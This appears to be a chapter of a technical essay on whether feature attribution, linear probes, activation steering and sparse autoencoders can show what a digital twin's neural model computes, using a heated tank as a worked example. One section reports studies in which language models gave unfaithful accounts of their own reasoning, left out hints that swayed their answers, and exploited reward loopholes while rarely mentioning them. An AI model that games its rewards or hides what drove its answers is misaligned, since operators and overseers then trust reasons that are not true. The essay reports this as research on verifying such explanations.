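Interventional Shapley values break the correlation between the two thermometers. The first thermometer then adds 6 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the scores are (6, 0). Conditional Shapley values keep the correlation, so whichever thermometer joins first adds 6 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3).

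Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version is right for a different purpose. The scores (6, 0) show which readings the model uses, while (3, 3) show which readings carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them. If the first thermometer failed permanently, (3, 3) would correctly suggest that engineers could rebuild the twin on the second one without losing anything.

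But (3, 3) is dangerous for an engineer worried about faulty sensors. Suppose the first thermometer drifts and reads 2 °C too high. The inputs are now 5 and 3, and the output jumps from 6 to 10. From the scores (6, 0), she could have seen that the second thermometer offers no protection. From (3, 3), she could easily have concluded that the twin adds the two readings, and expected the output to rise only to 8. Recomputing the conditional scores after the drift with the old records gives (7, 3), so the second thermometer still gets a score of 3 even though the model doesn't use it.

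*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats attribution as a causal problem and favours breaking the correlation between inputs. The usual objection is that this feeds the model impossible inputs, such as a reading of 3 from one thermometer and 0 from its duplicate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems both with breaking the correlation and with keeping it, which requires a further model of how the inputs are related.

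The objection has less force when the impossible input is a fault that could occur. Consider the family of models

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + k\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

As long as the thermometers agree, the last term is zero, so every value of k fits the records equally well. With k = 1 the model is 2x₁, and with k = −1 it is 2x₂. With k = 10 it is 11x₁ − 9x₂, and a drift of 2 °C in the first thermometer raises the output by 22. The conditional scores are (3, 3) for all of these models. The interventional scores for k = 10 are (33, −27), which are large enough to cause alarm. But if an input combination cannot occur even when equipment fails, the model's response to it doesn't affect safety and only distorts the interventional scores.

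The k a network ends up with may depend on the random numbers used in training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when inputs are redundant, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which would report the two thermometers as tied. The average is a reasonable summary of the training procedure, but the plant runs only one of those models, and its alarm may depend entirely on the thermometer that has drifted. In a twin with a tuner, the dependence could also switch from one thermometer to the other overnight without changing the forecasts.

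### Attribution on working twins

*TwinExplainer* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) applies feature attribution to a vehicle's digital twin, which uses deep learning on sensor data to predict the state of subsystems such as the engine, transmission, brakes and fuel system. Graphs show each sensor's contribution to single predictions and to the model as a whole, and a language model adds an explanation in words. The abstract describes these displays as intuitive for users but mentions no check against known faults.

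Kobayashi and Alam (2024), in *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin*, apply interpretability tools to predictions of remaining useful life, the time a component can run before it needs replacing. They expect explanations to reveal which operating conditions cause the wear and to build trust in the forecasts. They also say that how to measure an explanation's quality is an open question, and that researchers still need to study how explanations affect operators' trust and actions. This is a large gap for a safety case, because an explanation that builds trust without being accurate makes automation bias worse.

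Engineers should check whether, in vehicles with a confirmed fault, the highest score goes to a sensor on the broken part, but the result is harder to interpret than it looks. A twin might detect a blocked fuel line from the engine's temperature. The correct attribution would then point to the engine, and a method that pointed to the fuel line would be wrong about the twin even though it identified the faulty part. A more worrying case is a twin that relies on a shortcut, such as the spare thermometer that happened to be in use during every fouling episode. An accurate attribution will then look odd to an expert, who may find an inaccurate one sensible.

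### Tests of the scores themselves

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this point early in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers. A saliency map is a picture of an attribution that highlights the important pixels. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

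Plain gradients passed both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input's values.

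The same checks take little compute to run on a twin. If the scores for the tank highlight the last big temperature step whether the weights are trained or random, they reflect the temperature record rather than the model. A method that passes depends on the model in some way, but its scores may still be wrong.

A mathematical result limits what even a well-behaved method can establish. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a score to decide between two descriptions of a model near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one input increases. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete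 and linear. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The baseline includes values of the input outside the neighbourhood in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Under these assumptions, the worst-case true positive rate and worst-case true negative rate of any decision rule based on the score add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

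For example, suppose two twins of the tank predict its final temperature from the heater setting alone, with a baseline of 30 kW and an actual setting of 60 kW. The first predicts 35 °C at 30 kW and rises steadily to 50 °C at 60 kW. The second also predicts 35 °C at 30 kW, but climbs to 65 °C at 45 kW and then falls to 50 °C at 60 kW. Completeness requires the heater's score to be 50 − 35 = 15 for both. The scores don't show that turning the heater up from 60 kW lowers the second twin's forecast. A single query at 61 kW would show this, because the first twin would predict 50.5 °C and the second 49 °C.

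The theorem covers the worst case, and training on real records may well never produce the second twin, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to the input, using direct queries to determine the right answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. None of the datasets consisted of plant measurements over time.

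### Planted causes in time series

Researchers who test attributions on time series seldom know the correct attributions, so they usually rely on perturbation, altering the readings with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes more than when they alter other readings. Suppose an engineer replaces ten minutes of the tank's temperatures with their average for the year. This may create a jump that no tank could produce, and the forecast may change because of the jump rather than because those ten minutes mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on this sort of test in 2017 because they could not distinguish a bad attribution from a bad model or from damage to the input.

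Recent work tests feature attributions on synthetic data, where the informative part of the signal is known. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its position, so researchers can check whether high attribution scores fall on the pattern. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compares this kind of check with perturbation scores on the same synthetic series. Both papers deal with classification.

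*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) does something similar for forecasting, which is closer to what a twin does. Each synthetic example has four channels of 96 readings, from which the model forecasts the next 24. An independent coin flip for each channel determines whether it contains a driver of the future values. The paper uses synthetic data because tests on real data depend on how the researcher chooses to perturb the input.

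In tests that plant a known pattern in the data, an attribution that misses the pattern may still describe the network accurately, because the network may have found another way to the right answer. Researchers can reduce this doubt by deleting the pattern and confirming that the output changes, though this again relies on perturbing the input.

An engineer who has the heat balance can test the attribution method on simulated faults that matter to her. She can simulate a tank that fouls at a known minute while the heater stays at 60 kW, give the history to the twin, and check whether the attribution scores rise for readings after that minute. If they do, the result would support using the method on that twin for that kind of fault, and would be better evidence than a benchmark score from other networks.

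### Questions that attribution can answer

Defenders of attribution reply that critics expect one set of scores to serve every purpose. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of Shapley values, interventional and conditional. In a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking, as one would expect if interventional values identify the inputs that the model uses. In a second experiment, on gene data with a simulated drug response, conditional values recovered more of the genes that determined the response. Each kind was therefore useful for a different purpose, and in both cases the result could be checked.

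Sarpong and Commey similarly say that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A safety case that cites attributions should at least state the baseline and how the method handled correlated inputs, because a claim such as "the twin relies on both thermometers" means little without this information.

Feature attributions still support some sound inferences. If a model ignores an input completely, integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values give that input a score of exactly zero. An accurately computed score that is clearly non-zero therefore proves that the model uses the input somewhere between the baseline and the actual reading. This can expose some shortcuts. For example, if the time of day gets a clearly non-zero score in a forecast of the tank's temperature, the twin is using the time of day, and the engineer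 can investigate why. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

She can then test the suspicion directly by changing only the time of day and comparing the forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeating such queries once the question is clear. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing any of ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect over 90% of the models in which this can happen, with no false positives. At a tenth of a second per forecast, that would take a little over half an hour.

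The guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the network's output can change, which an engineer may not have. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of inputs she varies together, so attribution can help by suggesting which few of the sixty inputs to vary first. The safety case would then use the query results as evidence, not the attribution scores.

### Reasons written by a language model

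TwinExplainer uses a language model to describe another model's attributions, so its written explanations can be no more accurate than those attributions. When the twin itself is a language model, it can produce a reason without any attribution. An operator might read, "Alarm: the temperature is rising faster than the heater power explains, which suggests fouling."

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. A language model's explanation of its own output is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the model generates it like any other text, by predicting a plausible next word, and its training data are full of the reasons that people give. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit.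 When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as in school arithmetic.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because it becomes part of the input for the answer, but it can still leave things out. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so more detail did not mean the reasoning was complete.

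Further training on harder tasks raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also trained models in environments with a deliberate loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The models were from early 2025, and the hints were simple enough to use without any written working. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text carries part of the computation, so it should reveal more. The rates also differed between the two models, so a plant would have to retest how faithful its twin's stated reasons are after changing the base model.

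A plant's data can contain remarks like the professor's. Suppose the twin receives the shift log along with the sensor data, and an operator has written, "Wall probably fouled again." The twin raises an alarm and cites the temperature trend. The operator takes this as independent confirmation, but the alarm may only reflect his own comment. An engineer can test this by deleting the comment and running the twin again. If the alarm disappears, the stated reason was incomplete. She can also leave the comment in and replace the temperatures with those of a clean tank. If the alarm and its explanation stay the same, the trend was not the cause.

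The stated reason is also a claim about the tank, which she can check without knowing how the model produced it. If the twin reports that UA has fallen to 1 kW/K, she can test this by putting the measured temperatures into the heat balance. If the claim is correct, she would be justified in sending someone to clean the wall, but not in trusting the next alarm, because the model may have produced this one from the shift log.

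## Can physical quantities be found and changed inside the model?

An engineer who has the twin's weights can look for UA in the activations, which she can't do with attribution scores or the model's own explanations. She can train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the activations. She can also use activation steering, which means adding a direction to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. A probe can show that the activations contain information about UA, and steering can help show whether the forecast depends on that information.

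### How a linear probe works

A linear probe estimates a quantity s as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, plus a constant:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Training the probe adjusts only w and b and leaves the twin's weights unchanged. It minimises the squared error on examples whose true value the engineer knows. For UA, these could be histories she simulates with the heat balance. With w = (0.5, 0.3) and b = 0.2, the activation (3, 1) gives an estimate of 2 kW/K.

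She then measures the fit on examples that the probe has not seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average s̄ has an R² of 0. Some papers instead report the correlation between s and ŝ, which ignores errors of scale and offset. If the true values of UA are 1, 1.5 and 2 and the probe returns 2, 2.5 and 3, a fouled wall would look clean. The correlation would still be 1, but R² would be −5.

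Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe might compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, once a tank's temperature has settled, UA = Q/(T − 20), and a small neural network could learn that formula from activations that store only the temperature and the heater setting. But a linear probe can miss a quantity that the model encodes nonlinearly. Internò and colleagues found that a small neural network recovered the force better than a linear probe did in the early blocks of the orbit network, but that the linear probe matched it in the deeper blocks.

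### Controls for a misleading probe

A probe can fit very well and still read the wrong thing. Suppose every training record comes from a settled tank with the heater at 60 kW, so the clean tank is at 50 °C and the fouled one at 80 °C. If the activations store nothing but the temperature, a probe will learn

$$\widehat{UA} = 2 - \frac{T - 50}{30},$$

which is exactly right on these records. At 30 kW the fouled tank settles at 50 °C, and the probe returns 2 instead of 1. Testing it at heater settings left out of its training would expose the mistake.

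Another useful control is to train the same kind of probe on the model's raw input. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the twin has added nothing. The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same design. In a simulation of turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues read the total internal energy from a network's activations with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.32 from the raw input. But the energy in that simulation is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole region, and pressure is one of the inputs. Their probe on the activations used the same few weights at every location, while the one on the raw input had a separate weight for each location and so had far more weights to fit. A matched probe could have read the energy almost directly from the pressure, so the result is much less impressive than it looks.

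Random labels test whether the probe is simply memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced this control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control tasks give each type of word an arbitrary label, which the probe can learn only by memorising it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure of selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

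*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a good result on a parity task, which requires tracking odd and even. Probes trained on the correct labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while those trained on shuffled labels were 49.8% to 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing.

An untrained network is also worth probing, because random weights still preserve much of the input. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe identified parts of speech about as accurately from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, as from a random representation, but with much higher selectivity on ELMo. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so it is safer to use both an untrained network and a control task than to rely on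 either alone.

For the tank, the engineer should also hold out whole fouling episodes rather than single minutes. Neighbouring minutes are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one will do well on the other. If the plant has recorded only three episodes, she has closer to three independent examples than to 360.

### Reading gravity from a video model

Like UA in the tank, gravity in a video can't be read from a single frame and has to be inferred from how things move. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three video-generation models (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0). They rendered 200 clips of each of three scenarios (a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight) in a simulator, so they knew the true value of every quantity.

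Linear probes on the activations around the flying ball recovered the strength of gravity with an average R² of 0.92 in Wan, 0.90 in CogVideoX and 0.61 in Open-Sora, which was 0.31 to 0.69 higher than matched probes on the input. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the true values across videos, R² averaged −0.056. Averaging the activations over the entire picture instead of the area around the ball reduced the R² for gravity to between 0.13 and 0.23, so an auditor who used only the whole-picture average would have concluded that the models barely encoded gravity.

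Kneifl and colleagues then swapped the ball for a can, replaced the floor, moved the camera or added more balls, and applied the old probes unchanged. The median R² fell to 0.16, although the median correlation was still about 0.90. Most of the loss was an error of scale and offset. After they corrected these two numbers using ten videos of the new scene, the median R² rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. The same problem could arise if a plant moved a UA probe from one tank to another. The probe might still show which of two walls is dirtier but get both values wrong, and the engineer would need a few known values from the new tank to correct it.

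### Probes on time-series models

Time-series models are closer to what a plant would use. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on Chronos and on MOMENT, another open model, using seven kinds of synthetic series. One of these has an exact counterpart in the tank. In an AR(1) series, each value is a fixed multiple φ of the one before, plus noise. With a steady heater, the gap between the tank's temperature and its final value behaves this way, with

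$$\phi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{UA\,\Delta t}{C}\right).$$

For readings a minute apart, φ is 0.74 when the wall is clean and 0.86 when fouling has halved UA. Pandey and colleagues found that φ was among the easier quantities to recover, along with trends and sudden shifts in level. Frequencies and distortions of the time axis were the hardest. Chronos and MOMENT both encoded most quantities within roughly the first two layers, and Chronos gave lower errors on all seven kinds of series. Because φ changes with UA, it is plausible that a twin built on Chronos would carry something like UA in its activations.

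Real plant data mix several patterns, and the probes did worse on series that combined two. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to interference between concepts. They also report that the activation for a combined series is close to the sum of the activations for its parts, which should make mixtures fairly easy to read. Both findings can hold if small departures from the sum are enough to make a probe less accurate, but it is unclear how well a probe would work on a tank whose wall is fouling while operators adjust the heater. Comparisons between quantities are also rough, because Pandey and colleagues measured the fit by mean squared error, which depends on each quantity's units.

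In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) could not find a specific place where MOMENT distinguishes large oscillations from small ones. They suggest this is because the model, like many others, rescales its input first. For the tank, a rise from 50 to 65 °C has the same shape as one from 100 to 115 °C, so after rescaling the two may be identical by the time they reach the layers that make the forecast. Calculating UA requires knowing how much hotter the tank is than its surroundings, so a probe can't recover it unless the absolute temperature is preserved somewhere in the model.

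### Decodable but unused

A twin can carry UA in its activations without using it. Suppose each activation holds two numbers, the latest temperature and UA, and the output layer repeats the temperature as its forecast. A probe will read UA perfectly, and the forecasts will be right as long as the tank's temperature stays steady, so neither result shows whether the twin uses UA. To find out, the engineer has to change the second number from 2 to 1 and run the rest of the network again. If the forecast stays at 50 °C, the twin does not use UA.

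Kneifl and colleagues cite an earlier study of video models in which causal influence and decodability did not correlate across the network's layers. An auditor therefore can't use a high probe score to determine which layer matters for the output.

Another approach is to delete the direction that the probe found and check whether the forecast gets worse. Even if it doesn't, the twin may still need UA, because a network could store the same quantity along two directions and later layers could use the one that remains. The full title of *Refit the Probe* warns that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The engineer should therefore train a new probe after the deletion. If the new probe can still recover UA, the deletion did not remove it.

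### Steering Walrus

*Physics Steering*, by Fear and four colleagues, describes the most direct attempt to change physical quantities inside a physics foundation model. They experimented on Walrus, which predicts how a simulated system changes from one step to the next. The main experiments used shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The flow stays smooth and parallel (laminar) or rolls up into vortices, depending on the conditions.

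1. They chose two groups of simulations, 18 labelled as vortex flows and 10 as laminar.
2. They ran Walrus on both groups and recorded the activations at its last processing block, just before the decoder that turns activations back into physical fields.
3. They normalised the activations, averaged them within each group, and subtracted the laminar average from the vortex average. The difference, Δ, is the vortex direction.
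4. They added Δ to the activations at the same block during new runs, at every position and time step.

If a is the original activation and α the steering strength, the altered activation is

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2},$$

which they then rescaled to the length of a. For example, let a = (3, 4) and Δ = (0, 5), both of length 5. With α = 0.4, the formula gives (3, 6), and rescaling gives about (2.2, 4.5). The activation has turned toward Δ without growing. The strength α has no physical unit, so a value of 0.4 does not correspond to any particular amount of rotation.

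Subtracting the direction at strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 progressively removed two large vortices. Fear and colleagues recognized that this alone would prove little, because Walrus predicts changes in the flow, and an intervention that merely set those changes to zero would also leave the flow in its smooth initial state. They therefore added the direction to a laminar flow. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

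The paper's labels are inconsistent, and it doesn't explain why. The researchers removed vortices from a run whose settings appear in the paper's list of laminar simulations, and added vortices to a run whose settings appear in its list of vortex simulations. This may be a mistake, or runs with the same settings may develop differently. Either way, the researchers did not hold these settings out of the calculation of Δ.

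The diffusion direction came from comparing simulations with the same viscosity but a fifty-fold difference in how fast a dissolved substance spreads. Adding it at a strength of 0.1 blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The speed direction came from comparing identical simulations sampled at different intervals. The vortex formed earlier at a strength of 0.1 and later at −0.1.

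### Steering other simulated systems

Fear and colleagues then took directions from shear flow and added them to three other systems. In most cases, they first averaged each direction over space so that it no longer depended on where things happened in the original flow. All the tests used strengths of 0.1 and −0.1.

In a fluid heated from below, adding the vortex direction made convection start earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it did the opposite. In a simulation of two gases with shock waves, adding it created rotating features, mostly along the shock fronts, as expected. Adding the speed direction moved the shock fronts ahead but also created some unintended rotation. In a chemical reaction that forms moving spots, adding the vortex direction turned the spots into spirals. This was the strangest result, because no fluid flows in that system, so it can't have vortices in the usual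 sense.

Steering sometimes had the wrong effect. When Fear and colleagues kept the spatial detail of the vortex direction, adding and subtracting it both strengthened convection in the heated fluid. In shear flow, subtracting it inverted the pressure field, although less rotation should have flattened it. The averaged direction had more sensible but weaker effects, and even at a strength of 0.7 it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex. If the flow started far from the conditions that produce vortices, forcing one took so much steering that the pressure and one velocity component became completely distorted.

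The spirals are the best evidence that Walrus has some general representation of rotation. They also give reason to doubt it, because a direction that merely produces curved patterns would have the same effect in a system with no fluid.

### Valid physics, altered physics or a changed picture

Fear and colleagues ask the same question about their vortices. Walrus might introduce a small, physically possible disturbance and then correctly simulate its effects. It might simulate a consistent world with somewhat different physics. Or it might only make the output look more like a vortex. Measurements could distinguish between these three possibilities.

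| Measurement | Valid physics | Consistent but altered physics | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop steering, then run an ordinary solver from the last steered frame | The solver and Walrus agree on what follows | They agree only after a change to a parameter, such as viscosity | No parameter value makes them agree |
| Check conservation of mass and the energy budget | Both balance | Both balance with the changed parameter | At least one fails |
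| Compare the energy spectrum, which shows how much energy is in eddies of each size | It matches ordinary vortex flows | It matches flows with the changed parameter | It matches neither |

Fear and colleagues steered Walrus at every step, so the steering has to stop before the solver takes over. If the vortex then fades at once, Walrus was not simulating a vortex that could sustain itself.

Another check, particularly suited to shear flow, is to track the total squared vorticity, where vorticity is the local rate of spin. In a two-dimensional incompressible flow with periodic edges and no outside forcing, viscosity can only reduce this total. A smooth shear layer can still roll up into a vortex because it already contains the spin. If the total kept rising under steering, the intervention would be adding spin that the equations don't allow.

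The paper reports none of these measurements. Its evidence is visual, and Fear and colleagues call physical validity an open problem. They note that the pressure and velocity changed along with the picture of the fluid, and that new vortices tended to appear in sensible places. A purely cosmetic change to one field is therefore unlikely, but a model trained on thousands of vortices could also have learned what their pressure and velocity usually look like.

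They also steered at the last processing block, after which only the decoder remains. The steering therefore came after nearly all of Walrus's computation for that time step, though the altered frame became input for the next one. The experiment shows that the direction affects Walrus's output, but it is much weaker evidence that the earlier blocks use a vortex direction to compute how a fluid moves.

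*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) measures the effect of steering on the physics more directly. It examines Shellflow, a model trained on public data from the ATLAS experiment at CERN to generate particle collisions. Z bosons can decay into pairs of muons, and they show up in the data as a peak at the Z boson's mass. The researchers found a direction that moves this peak to a chosen mass while leaving two other peaks and the background mostly unchanged. But steering also made the Z peak broader, which plots of single collisions would not have shown. A peak's width carries physical information too, so steering changed more than the Z boson's mass.

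### When the probe is also the judge

In steering experiments on video models, the result depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, studied VideoMAE, which in this experiment converted videos into activations but did not generate video from them. He trained a probe to separate physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen and reappears somewhere else. The probe did best on layer 5, with 70.1% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. He then added the probe's direction to the activations and used the same probe to classify the result.

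At a strength of 5, the probe called every video impossible, and at −5 it called every video possible. This changed the verdict for 25% and 75% of the videos, because the probe had already called about three-quarters of them impossible. At layer 5 the result is close to guaranteed by arithmetic. If v is w divided by its length, then

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert,$$

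so a large enough α produces whichever verdict one wants, and would do so even if VideoMAE had learned nothing about physics. Half of the test videos really were possible, so a probe that calls them all impossible is right only half the time.

Alam also found that steering worked at layers 0 to 5 and had no effect at layers 6 to 11, and he concluded that the model represents physics at layer 5 and earlier. But he measured the effect at layer 5, which changes to later layers cannot reach, so steering at layers 6 to 11 would have shown no effect wherever the representation was. He does show that changes at layers 0 to 4 carry forward to layer 5, and he names decoding the steered activations into video as a next step.

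Kneifl and colleagues tested whether steering changes the generated video. They took balls that would otherwise have rolled left, steered the activations to the right early in generation, and counted how many balls changed direction. Steering to the left, as a control, turned none of them around. Asking for a ball rolling right in the text prompt turned around 30% in Wan, 4% in Open-Sora and 1.7% in CogVideoX. Steering to the right turned around more balls than the prompt did in all three models, so this direction in the activations does affect the motion. But they could not steer any other quantity, including gravity. The probes that were accurate for those quantities used averages over many positions, and adding an averaged direction back at every position did not produce usable results. There is therefore good evidence that the models represent gravity, but no evidence yet that they use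 it.

### Steering a forecast

Wiliński and colleagues applied steering to Chronos and MOMENT. They subtracted the median activations for constant series from those for series with a trend or a regular cycle, then added the difference, multiplied by a strength λ, at every layer. Given a constant series, the steered models produced a rising or oscillating one, or a mixture of the two when the researchers combined the trend and cycle differences. Steering worked with λ = 1 in MOMENT but required about 0.1 in Chronos. Steering a single position in the series did not give the intended output, so the researchers had to steer every position. They also made recordings of normal heartbeats resemble abnormal ones.

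*EIDOS* (2026) introduces another time-series model and repeats the steering experiment on real measurements, adding a trend to weather data and a cycle to solar data. These experiments show that a user can steer a forecast into a chosen shape, but not that the models use the same directions when they forecast an ordinary series. A trend is also much simpler than a heat-transfer coefficient, and none of the steering studies used a model fine-tuned on a single plant.

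An engineer with the tank's heat balance could run a stricter test by simulating clean and fouled histories, averaging the twin's activations for each group, and taking the difference between the averages. The two groups need the same average temperature and heater setting. Otherwise the difference will largely reflect higher temperature, and adding it to the activations will raise the forecast whether or not the twin encodes anything about the wall.

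Suppose she adds the fouling direction while the twin forecasts a clean tank that has settled at 50 °C with the heater at 60 kW, and the forecast climbs to 80 °C. The final temperature corresponds to UA = 60/(80 − 20) = 1 kW/K. If the forecast starts rising at 0.075 °C per second, the heat balance also gives UA = 1 kW/K at the start, and the steered twin is behaving like a fouled tank. If the twin instead keeps the clean tank's time constant of 200 s, the forecast starts rising at 0.15 °C per second, and the heat balance gives UA = (60 − 400 × 0.15)/30 = 0 at the start and 1 kW/K at the end. Both forecasts would look like ordinary heating curves on a plot, but no fouled tank with a constant UA could produce the second one.

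## Do sparse autoencoders make the model's internal features readable?

A probe can only find a quantity that the engineer has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the method that crosscoders extend to two models, instead learns its own set of features, and the engineer then tries to work out what each one stands for.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback, as described in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), is that one active feature also partly activates others.

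Suppose the activations of the tank's twin hold only two numbers, but the network stores three features in them, for a fouled wall, a change of heater setting and a faulty thermometer. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{wall}} = (1,\,0), \quad d_{\text{heater}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{sensor}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

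If only the wall feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0. The next layer therefore receives a signal for wall fouling and none for the other two features.

This works only while few features are active at once. If the wall fouls and the heater setting changes, the activation is about (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. If the thermometer fails as well, the three directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none of the three had happened.

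### Encoder, selection and decoder

An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations alone. For an activation h it computes

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

The encoder, W_enc, subtracts a constant b from the activation h and computes a strength for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength f_j by that feature's direction d_j and adds the results to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant to minimize the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², but leaves the twin's own weights unchanged.

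For the three directions above, with b = 0 and k = 1, the activation (0.9, 0.1) gives readings of about 0.90, −0.36 and −0.54. The SAE keeps the 0.90 and rebuilds the activation as (0.9, 0), with a loss of 0.01.

The loss has no terms for walls or heaters, so the engineer has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. Some features may never reach the top k, so researchers often add a second term to the loss that trains these dead features to reduce the remaining error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that features can also collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. In the tank's twin, a feature for the fouled wall might be inactive whenever the heater runs at 90 kW, because a more specific feature covers that case. An engineer watching only the general feature would think the wall had become clean.

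### Walrus on a shear flow

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied the method to Walrus in *Sparse probes and murky physics*. They used simulated shear flow, the same system in which Fear and colleagues had steered Walrus using averaged differences. Walrus had been trained on shear flow, so it did not have to extrapolate in this study.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald took activations of 2,816 numbers from block 20 of the network's 40 and trained an SAE with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time. That is too many features to examine by hand, so they used enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow, to choose which to look at. For each feature, they added up its strength over the whole flow at each time step, then calculated the rank correlation between the resulting curve and the enstrophy curve. Rank correlation is 1 whenever sorting the time steps by either curve's values gives the same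 order, even if the curves have different shapes.

In Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's reference simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. They set the significance threshold at 0.30, the 99th percentile of the correlations they got by shuffling the enstrophy values across time steps 100 times. They report that about 10% of the features passed in the text, but 6% in a figure caption. At most about 1% would pass by chance. Even 6% of the 22,528 features is about 1,350, and they conclude that enstrophy does little to single out the ones that matter.

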